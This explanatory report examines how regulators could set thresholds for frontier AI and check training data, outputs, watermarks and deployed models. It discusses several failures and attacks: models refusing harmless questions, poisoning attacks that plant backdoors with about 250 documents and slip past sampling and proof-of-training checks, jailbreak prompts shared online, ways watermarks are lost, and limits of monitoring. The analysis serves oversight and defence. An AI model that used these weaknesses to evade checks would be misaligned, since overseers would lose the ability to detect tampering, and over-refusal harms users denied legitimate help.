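The weakness of a $1 billion spending threshold is that a smaller company might build something dangerous. If it became cheap to build a model that could help make a biological weapon, the threshold would miss many developers of dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. They are less worried that a large developer would split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, because other areas of law already treat companies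 under common control as one.

LawAI, a legal think tank, prefers combining compute thresholds with other measures to using thresholds based on the developer alone. California combined compute and revenue thresholds in SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer of such a model counts as "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

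A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects small firms, but it would miss a company that used investors' money to train an enormous model before selling anything. A spending threshold would cover that company.

### Measuring the danger directly

Legislators use compute, revenue and spending as proxies for whether a model can do something dangerous. The US government chose to measure dangerous capabilities directly, at least for hacking. In its executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers that join the voluntary scheme can then give the government early access to that model.

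A benchmark like this could identify a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a compute threshold would miss. Keeping the questions secret would prevent developers from training on them and attackers from learning from them, but it would also prevent companies from seeing the threshold and planning for it.

CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), that officials had finished the framework in August but had not released it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes.

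| Trigger | Threshold | Can a developer know before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: training compute | 10^25 operations | Yes | Not independently | A small model distilled from a larger one |
| California: compute, plus revenue for large developers | 10^26 operations; $500 million a year | Mostly | Revenue more easily than compute | A capable model trained with less compute |
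| Ball and Ramakrishnan: spending on AI development | $1 billion a year | Yes | Through company accounts | A dangerous model from a small company |
| US order: cyber capability | Classified | No | No | A model dangerous only in biology |

These triggers can give different results. Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue spends $300 million a year on research and trains the 200-billion-parameter model described above. The EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk. California would not treat it as a frontier model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would not cover the company. Whether the US government designated it would depend on a test the start-up could not see.

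Writing a capability trigger is harder than choosing a number of operations. The law would have to name an ability and a level, such as breaking into a defended test network without human help, because "dangerous" is too vague to enforce. It would also have to specify the test conditions, or two honest testers could reach different verdicts on the same model. A model that fails a test on its first try may pass with more time, better tools or 50 attempts.

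Some abilities also appear partway through training, when they are hardest to measure. And a company that has duties only after finding a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public still depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models.

Capability thresholds can work inside a company. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use them to decide when a model needs stronger security or tighter limits on its release. But these companies wrote their own thresholds, and a legal threshold has to work even when a developer would rather stay below it.

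Other measures are less ready for use. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose limits on a system's agency, meaning how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. Testers would estimate these qualities from the model's internal activity, and the limits could be lower in sensitive settings such as power grids. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the method still needs empirical validation.

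### A cheap filter, then a test

Compute and capability triggers work better together. LawAI calls compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement. Ansari also considers compute useful for a first screening but insufficient on its own. Under a combined scheme, developers would have to test any model above a compute threshold they know in advance, and the results would determine which further rules apply. Developers above the threshold would have to test regardless of what they expect to find, so they couldn't avoid the duty by not looking for dangerous capabilities.

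The US could adopt this arrangement without revealing its benchmark. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen so that developers know whether the government will review their models. Officials would update the screen.

The first filter should probably be fairly low, because testing a harmless model unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than missing a dangerous one that may then reach the public untested. A low threshold would still be a burden if it brought in hundreds of small developers and every test took months, so the first round of testing would have to be short. A separate spending threshold could also cover a large developer whose best model used little training compute.

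No filter of this kind would reliably find a dangerous model built cheaply by a small company. The EU's power to designate individual models helps only if someone notices the model first. Legislators will also have to keep changing the thresholds. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department is to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

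## What could a regulator check about training data?

A compute threshold takes into account how much data a model was trained on, but not what the data contained. If two developers each trained a 200-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and only one included a library of virology papers, both models would have the same training compute. A regulator would have to look at the data to tell them apart.

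A regulator might check whether the developer took text it had no right to use, and whether the data are unrepresentative, like triage records from a hospital that rarely treats children. It might also look for dangerous material, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, and for tampering, where someone has planted documents that teach the model to misbehave. Dangerous material and tampering are the hardest to find, because a tiny amount of either can matter in a collection of billions of documents.

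### What developers have to publish

The weakest check is to make developers describe their data. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required the developer of a new general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the European Commission. The developer names the large public datasets it used and states whether it licensed private data or trained on its users' messages. It also lists the top tenth of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies may list fewer.

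California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to provide a similar summary. The summary covers where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic (software-generated) data.

These summaries help a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer scraped its site, but they help much less with safety. If a developer scraped ten million domains, the top tenth is a million names, and a small forum where people trade advice on toxins would probably be among the nine million left out. No one has to compare the summary with the data, either. Under the AI Act's preamble, the EU's AI Office should check that developers meet this duty, but without going through the training data work by work for copyright.

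Article 10 of the Act goes further, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and its duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. The data used to develop a high-risk system, such as a hiring or triage tool, must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The provider must document where the data came from and how it cleaned and labelled them. It must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could harm people.

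An inspector can test whether data are representative if the system has a known purpose. Suppose patients over 85 make up 10 percent of the people who come to an emergency department but only 1 percent of a triage tool's training records. The inspector can compare the two figures and ask for more records from that age group. A frontier model has no fixed use, so nobody can say which population its data should represent.

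A regulator could also require records that stay private. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a minimum: the source of each part of the data, how the developer collected it and under what licence, the filtering rules, and the dataset version used in training. The log would also cover decisions, including who approved the training run and who waived a rule to let in a particular source. An investigator would probably find the waivers most useful, since they show where the developer knew of a problem. But the developer keeps the log itself, so a regulator couldn't use it to detect a source the developer failed to record.

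Few governments are ready to use such records. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for overseeing data, supply chains and open-source AI.

### Four thousand items, checked by hand

Sampling is a stronger check, because someone has to look at the data. China has detailed public rules for it. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) as national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. Its main figures come from a document of the same name by TC260 (2024), the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

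The standard is mainly for chatbots and other generative services that could influence public opinion. It lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy and, for services such as medical advice, serious inaccuracy.

A developer samples each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, before and after collecting data from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", which mainly means that it carries one of the listed risks, the developer may not use that source. The developer then filters the remaining data using keywords, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and human spot checks before the tests, which are the last step.

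| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | What a bare pass allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable | 160 bad items in 4,000 |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable | 2 million bad items in a sample of 100 million |
| Answers to risky questions, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable | 100 bad answers in 1,000 |
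| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused | 15 refused |

The manual check works well for common faults. If the sample is random and the readers can recognise the faults, 4,000 items are enough to measure the share of bad ones to within about 0.6 percentage points, whether the whole collection has a million items or a billion. A collection in which 5 percent of the items were bad would pass fewer than one time in 500. But a collection of a billion documents could still pass with 4 percent of them bad, which is 40 million documents.

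As written, the rules for lawful sourcing are stricter. Developers need a licence for open-source data, a contract for purchased data, collection records for scraped data and permission to use their customers' messages. To check for personal information, the assessor draws another 4,000 items. Each must either contain no personal information or be used with the person's consent. If one item in a thousand broke this rule, the collection would pass less than 2 percent of the time.

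Any large scrape of the web would have difficulty passing that test, so assessors seem unlikely to apply it literally. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the draft by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, reports that several Chinese lawyers consider the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property hard to enforce.

### The question bank and the test account

The standard also covers the finished model's answers. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and updates them every month. At least 50 questions cover each of the political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 cover each of the other risks. People and software each judge the answers to 1,000 of the questions.

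Two more question banks test refusals. The model should refuse the questions in the first. It has to answer nearly all of those in the second, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age and health. Without the second bank, a developer could pass by making the model refuse anything related to politics. A regulator worried about biological weapons could copy this design, since a model that refused all biology questions would be safe in that respect but useless to doctors.

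A public-facing service must be registered before launch, and TC260's document told companies to submit their assessment report with the application. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise describes the rest of the process from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The company gives test accounts to officials, who question the model themselves or perhaps have agencies do it. If the answers do not satisfy the officials, the company adjusts the model and the questioning is repeated. No company formally fails, but officials can keep a service offline for as long as this takes. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* puts the usual review at two to five months.

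By October 31, 2026, companies had completed this process for 1,245 services, according to a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026), the country's internet regulator. Another 955 applications built on registered models had gone through a simpler procedure. The regulator publishes only the successes, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up or whether the data checks ever stopped anyone.

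The data checks may not be rigorous. The standard is formally a recommendation, and its test methods are in an appendix marked "for reference". Developers may hire an outside firm to run the tests, but according to Bit Wise almost all do the testing themselves. A company could also train on forbidden data and hide this from officials. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese standards, says it is unclear how far companies will follow them in the rush to build new models.

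There is also some evidence that officials are strict, though it concerns models' answers more than their training data. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, says provincial officials often demand higher scores than the standard requires. It advises developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent.

The standard is much more useful as an example of how to sample data than of what to look for. It focuses mainly on political censorship, and its list of 31 risks doesn't mention weapons, so a collection full of papers on making viruses more dangerous might pass every data check. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for these. The draft of the national standard dropped the passage.

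The system also covers nearly all public chatbots, and it applies the same pass marks to a recipe assistant as to a leading general-purpose model. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling with the number of applications and was considering reserving the thorough review for high-risk models.

### 250 documents in a billion

An attacker can tamper with a model by publishing poisoned web pages and waiting for a developer to scrape them. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user's message contains a certain trigger. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. If the share were one document in a thousand, for example, the attacker would need a million documents in a collection of a billion.

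In 2025 Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly grew as models and their training data got larger. About 250 were enough in every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The experiment does not establish that 250 documents would be enough to cause more harmful behaviour, or to plant a backdoor in a frontier model many times larger.

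Suppose 250 such documents are hidden among a billion and an assessor draws 4,000 at random, as under the Chinese standard. The chance of drawing at least one is:

1 − (1 − 250 / 1,000,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.001

That is about 0.1 percent, and the assessor would still have to recognise the document as poisoned. For a 95 percent chance of drawing a poisoned document, the assessor would need a sample of about 12 million, which 100 people would take a year to read at a minute per document.

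Software can search a much larger sample. The 10 percent sample that the standard requires would contain about 25 poisoned documents on average. But the standard allows 2 million bad items in that sample, so the collection would pass even if the software recognised all 25. A pass rate is the wrong kind of rule for poisoning, and it would be better to investigate the source of any poisoned document found.

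The standard requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors. The assessor checks that the developer has a method for this and keeps records of using it. The standard sets no minimum success rate, so a poor method may satisfy the rule.

### Proving which data a model learned from

Sampling also assumes that the assessor has the real data. A dishonest developer could train on one collection and hand over another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to catch this, called proof of training data.

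The developer gives a trusted verifier a transcript of the training run. It contains the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A government that repeated every model's full run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined, so the verifier repeats only a few short stretches. For each stretch, it loads a checkpoint, trains it on the data that supposedly came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts a gap that is small relative to how far the model's weights moved during that stretch.

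Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test that the verifier can apply to every stretch. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. They measure this as:

memorisation = average loss on texts held back from training − loss on this text

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer really trained on a batch of data between two checkpoints, memorisation of that batch should jump at the second.

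The verifier can also use the size of the jumps to work out the most that the developer could have skipped. Suppose 10 percent of the held-back texts' jumps fall below a certain level. If the developer had skipped the whole batch, about 10 percent of the batch's jumps should fall below that level too. If only 1 percent do, the developer can have skipped at most about a tenth of the batch.

A third measure prevents the developer from working backwards from the finished model to a fake training history. The verifier requires the developer to set the starting weights and the order of the data with a random seed calculated from the dataset, so changing the dataset changes both.

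In experiments on language models, these methods detected every published attack on an earlier scheme, and they can add as little as 1.3 percent to the cost of the original training run. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient test would almost certainly miss a change to only a few data points. A developer that secretly added 250 documents would therefore probably not be caught.

Exact replay would remove this weakness, but it is impossible in ordinary training because computers round their sums. Suppose a chip rounds every sum to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so two runs on the same data end with slightly different models.

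In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that makes different kinds of chip add numbers and read the data in the same order. It published the model with its pretraining data and a checkpoint for every 100 pretraining steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get the published result down to the last bit, so a replay should reveal even one undeclared document.

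No ordinary computer could replay the whole run alone, so Gensyn wants many auditors to check a few steps each. Until they have covered every step, their chance of catching hidden data depends on how a cheating developer spread it across the steps. Suppose auditors replay a random 5 percent of the steps. If the developer spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 steps, the auditors have about a three in a million chance of missing them all. If it put all 250 into one step, they would miss them 95 percent of the time.

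Gensyn published everything, but a frontier developer would not want to, because its data and weights are worth a great deal to competitors and spies. It would have to trust the verifier with them instead. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which applies selective replay to fine-tuning done by an outside contractor, also requires this trust, because the auditor sees the checkpoints and data for every stretch of training it replays.

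Cryptography offers a possible way around this. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. However, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider that proving the full training process of a large language model would take too much computation to be practical. In their method, the developer instead commits to the finished model's weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Generating the proof took 131 seconds for the parts of a 13-billion-parameter model that the method covered. This is fast enough to be practical, but it checks only the model's predictions, not the training data.

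Even replaying every training step exactly proves only that the developer trained on the data it declared. A developer that had unknowingly scraped 250 poisoned pages would include them in its declaration and pass the check.

### Taking dangerous material out

Developers can also filter out material that would teach a model something dangerous. The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, they first removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then judged them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the total compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

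The researchers then tried to teach the models the material that had been filtered out, as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model might. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. This resistance is especially useful for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them.

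The protection was weaker when the researchers put the missing information into the prompt, because the filtered models could still use it. A model connected to a search engine might therefore recover much of what the filter removed. A more capable model might also work out some of it from the ordinary biology left in its training data. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because models learn to fix vulnerabilities and to exploit them from the same code and bug reports.

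A regulator could test a developer's filter much more easily than search the whole collection. It could mix 1,000 known dangerous documents into a harmless batch, run the filter and count how many get through. If the filter missed ten, and the full collection had contained 100,000 similar documents, about 1,000 would remain. The test would not measure how well the filter catches kinds of dangerous documents that the regulator had not included. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

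A regulator could reasonably delay a release because the developer's data records were false or its filter did not work. But good records would not be enough to clear a frontier model, since the model may have learned dangerous skills from harmless material. They would still help the regulator decide what to test because, as Choi and colleagues point out, auditors can target their examination better if they know what a model learned from. If the records include a large collection of working software exploits, for example, testers should start by testing the model's hacking ability.

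## What could a regulator check about a model's outputs?

A regulator can examine a model's answers with little more than an account, even if the developer refuses to share its training data. It can test a sample of answers before release and check that AI-made content carries an identifying mark. Once the model is in use, it can also ask the developer for information from its logs.

### What 1,000 clean tests prove

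Suppose testers draw 1,000 requests at random from those that customers are likely to send, and the model answers all of them acceptably. The testers may simply have been lucky. If the true failure rate were 0.3 percent, the chance of 1,000 clean tests in a row would be:

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is no higher than 0.3 percent, because a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5 percent of the time. For n tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

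A service that answers a million requests a day could pass this test and still fail up to 3,000 times a day. The testers would need to run 3 million tests without a failure to bring that limit down to one failure a day.

Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that nobody saw in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that researchers should ask how thorough the search for the side effect was. This question also matters for AI, because the limit doubles to 6,000 a day if graders notice only half of a model's failures.

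The test requests also have to resemble real ones. China's test of 1,000 answers uses questions the developer wrote, so a good score is weak evidence about what customers will get. Customers' messages would be more realistic, but they may contain medical or financial details. Testers can protect privacy by writing the requests themselves, with some loss of realism.

### Certification against a published limit

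The AI Act sets no maximum failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set and publish one in advance, much as governments set speed limits knowing that some drivers will still crash. The authority would also define the conditions in which the system must work, which for a car's camera might include glare and a scratched lens.

The developer would then run a test called RoMA. It starts with an input the system handles correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. Software makes many slightly altered copies and, for each one, records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester can estimate how often a wrong answer would score highest, even if none did in the sample. A second tool repeats the process for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling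 error.

The regulator would not need the model's weights, and another tester could repeat the test and challenge the certificate.

Very low limits are a problem, though. Levy and Perl use automatic emergency braking as their example and borrow aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, but they report no measured failure rate. Their margin for error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which also determines how many samples a tester needs:

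n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Here t is the margin and α is the chance that the true rate is above the calculated limit. For a margin of one in a billion and 99 percent confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10^18. Even if each image counted as an hour of driving, a computer testing a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. Relying instead on a run of tests with no failures would take about 4.6 billion images at the same confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their bound is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

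A looser limit is more practical. If the authority allowed a hospital triage tool one serious misjudgement in 10,000 patients, 30,000 cases without one would be enough by the rule of three. But a tool with half the allowed error rate would have only a 22 percent chance of passing that test. A larger test that tolerated a few mistakes would pass more of the good tools, but it would take more of doctors' time. They have to decide the right answer for every case, and at five minutes each, even 30,000 cases would take 2,500 hours.

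The method suits language models less well. When testers add random typing errors to a prompt, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. The estimates can still be accurate. In one check against exact counts, they were within 0.17 percentage points. The certificate also does not cover unfair treatment, deliberate attacks or any conditions the authority did not list. That makes it much more suitable for a braking system than for a frontier model, which customers may ask anything.

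### Getting it right every time

Language models can also give different answers to nearly the same question. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that are not steaming. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related tasks and asked each of 18 models every question six times. The usual score is the share of individual answers that are right. Their stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

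| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Small differences on one try become large ones over 16. Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind over 16, although 4.4 points of its shortfall came from refusing harmless questions. A model that gets a question right on five out of six tries has an ordinary score of 83 percent, but the chance that four of the six tries, picked at random, are all right is one in three.

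Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking a question once will expose the first kind of error but may miss the second. Asking it in only one form is also risky. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced only 11.

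A model's score can also depend on its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's stricter score fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent when it was set to reason less before answering. A developer could therefore pass a test with the model set to reason more, then sell it set to reason less, unless the regulator tests both settings.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrong, so their scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes about what was in a picture, which is only indirect evidence about whether a model consistently refuses dangerous requests. But a regulator could use the same design to test refusals, and repeating questions takes little work when software does the grading. In this study, another model graded the answers, and an audit found that only 3 percent of those marked wrong might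 have been right. A safety regulator would need to audit the answers marked right even more carefully, because a missed failure could be dangerous.

### Users who look for faults

Random tests estimate how often a model fails on ordinary requests, but someone who wants a dangerous answer will keep trying. If a model refuses a request 99 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who asks 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

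A user may also find a prompt that defeats the safeguards almost every time. If one prompt in ten million does this, 1,000 random tests have only a one in 10,000 chance of including one. But a user who finds such a prompt can post it online, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it will be close to 100 percent. The 3/n limit doesn't apply to these users' requests, because they are not a random sample.

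Red teams search for such prompts before attackers find them. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the team can repeat it to measure how reliably it works. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the testers' skill, time and access to the model. Red teamers also choose each attempt based on the last one, so 1,000 failed attacks do not put an upper limit of 0.3 percent on any failure rate.

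A regulator should ask who did the red-teaming and how long they spent, as well as what they found, because two weeks of work by specialists is much better evidence than an afternoon by generalists. After the developer fixes a fault, the red team should try variations on the attack, since the fix may block only the original wording. Red-teaming raises few privacy concerns because the testers write the prompts themselves. Specialists are expensive, so it makes sense to concentrate them on models that could do serious harm.

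### Marks on AI-made content

A regulator can also check whether people can tell that a model's output came from a machine. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

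The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out a voluntary way to comply. The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories use two marks on most content because no single technique is reliable enough.

A regulator could check whether a file carries a signed provenance record, which states that AI made or altered the content. The provider signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed the file since.

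The other is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the content itself. It is the only mark available for plain text, which has nowhere to attach a record. As Raschka explains, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to score each possible next word, and is more likely to choose words with good scores. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it.

In a simplified version, the key favours half of the available words at each step. Ordinary text would contain about 50 percent favoured words by chance, and the watermark might raise this to 60 percent. A 50-word passage of ordinary text would reach 60 percent about one time in ten, so the detector would be nearly useless at that length. At 200 words this would happen about three times in 1,000, and at 1,000 words less than once in a billion.

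The Code exempts very short text and requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. A university that used the simplified detector on 10,000 human-written passages of 200 words would wrongly flag about 30 of them. The Code accounts for such errors by letting providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) is narrower. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, and applies to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users. These providers must put hidden marks in their output, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. Legislators amended the Act in 2025 to start on August 2, 2026.

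Marks are easy to lose, sometimes by accident:

| What someone does | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a screenshot of an image | Lost | May survive |
| Pastes text into an email | Lost | Survives if the passage is long enough |
| Paraphrases text, or translates it and back | Lost | Weakened or lost |
| Runs an open-weight model with marking switched off | None | None |

The Code requires developers to test their marks against ordinary changes like these and against deliberate attacks. An attacker might copy a mark onto a genuine recording to make it look fake. A regulator could repeat the tests by altering 1,000 marked images and counting how many the detector still recognises. But the Code sets no minimum success rate, so the regulator would have to set one.

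Even an intact watermark proves little about who came up with a text's content. Android Authority reports that Anthropic's watermark can only indicate how likely it is that its model Claude wrote part of a text. It cannot show that a person or another company's model wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark because Claude tidied or translated it. The law partly accounts for this in published text. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) notes that AI text on matters of public interest needs no visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

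The drawbacks of watermarking seem modest. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic says its watermark uses no extra tokens and cannot be traced to a person or conversation. Critics argued that steering word choices must make the writing worse, but the Code's co-chair, Kalina Bontcheva, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. People may upload confidential documents to detectors, so the Code requires providers to delete the content immediately after checking it.

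Marking is a reasonable requirement for deepfakes and other content that could deceive people. It doesn't reduce the danger of content that is harmful for other reasons, such as instructions for attacking a power grid.

### Watching the model in use

Logs record what customers actually ask, which people designing tests before release have to guess. If reviewers check 1,000 random answers a day for 30 days and find no failures, the 3/n upper limit on the failure rate falls to one in 10,000, or 100 failures a day for the service with a million daily requests. This holds only if the model and its users stay much the same. Uuk reports that the EU's AI Office told developers in July 2026 that analysing how people use a model can form part of their monitoring after release.

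Random reviews will miss most rare misuse, so a company might have software screen every request. Suppose 100 of the million daily requests are dangerous, and the software catches 99 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,100 alerts a day, of which 99 would be real. At two minutes per alert, reading them all would take 42 people working eight hours a day.

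In March 2026 CAISI published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study by Rao, Keller and colleagues that drew on three workshops and 87 papers. The study found no trusted standards for monitoring, and one participant complained that "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants also cited cost, a shortage of qualified staff and the lack of reliable correct answers to compare a model's outputs with.

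Removing names from a log may not be enough to protect users' privacy, because times and details of activity can still identify someone. Some companies analyse conversations in groups and publish only the overall patterns. This protects individuals better, but a regulator investigating one attack would need the details that the grouping removes. The EU's marking Code lets providers log outputs to help recognise AI-made content, but it creates no general duty to keep users' prompts. Without the prompt, a regulator may be unable to tell whether an answer such as "heat it to 37 degrees" is about making yoghurt or growing a pathogen.

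Logs are also often split among several organizations. A hospital might buy a triage assistant from a software firm that built it on a frontier developer's model. The developer may have the model's answers, the software firm knows how it set up the assistant, and only the hospital knows what happened to the patient. Rao and colleagues note that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing such records. A regulator could require each company to keep a small random sample of its logs and any records linked to a suspected incident, with a fixed deletion date and strict limits on access. This would cost much less than keeping everything and expose fewer people's data.

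Incident reports can bring these pieces together after something goes wrong, and some laws set deadlines for them. But companies have little incentive to report their own failures, and Rao and colleagues found that public databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. Drug regulators have long had similar trouble with voluntary reports. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that their guidance advises against using the number of reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Ten reports about an AI model might reflect ten failures or 10,000. Reports are still useful as warnings, because testers can learn what to look for from a single well-documented failure.

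Open-weight models are the hardest to monitor because when people run a model on their own computers, its developer receives no logs and may never hear about a failure. A regulator that wants the developer to check such a model's outputs therefore has to require the check before the weights are published.

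## How do pre-release tests and pilots work?

Before release, a developer can still hold a model back, whether it plans to host the model or publish the weights, so this is the best time to test whether someone could do serious damage with the model. The steps are similar whoever runs the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is a useful example because both the company and the British government published results.

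### From a feared harm to a release decision

Testers start by defining the harm they fear in terms they can test. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of danger, the highest of which is "Critical". A model is Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. The second ability is easier to test, since testers can build a well-defended network, give the model a goal and see whether it succeeds.

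The developer and the testers then agree on access. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off from November 10 to 13, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Testers need a version without safeguards to see everything the model can do, and one with safeguards to see what customers will get.

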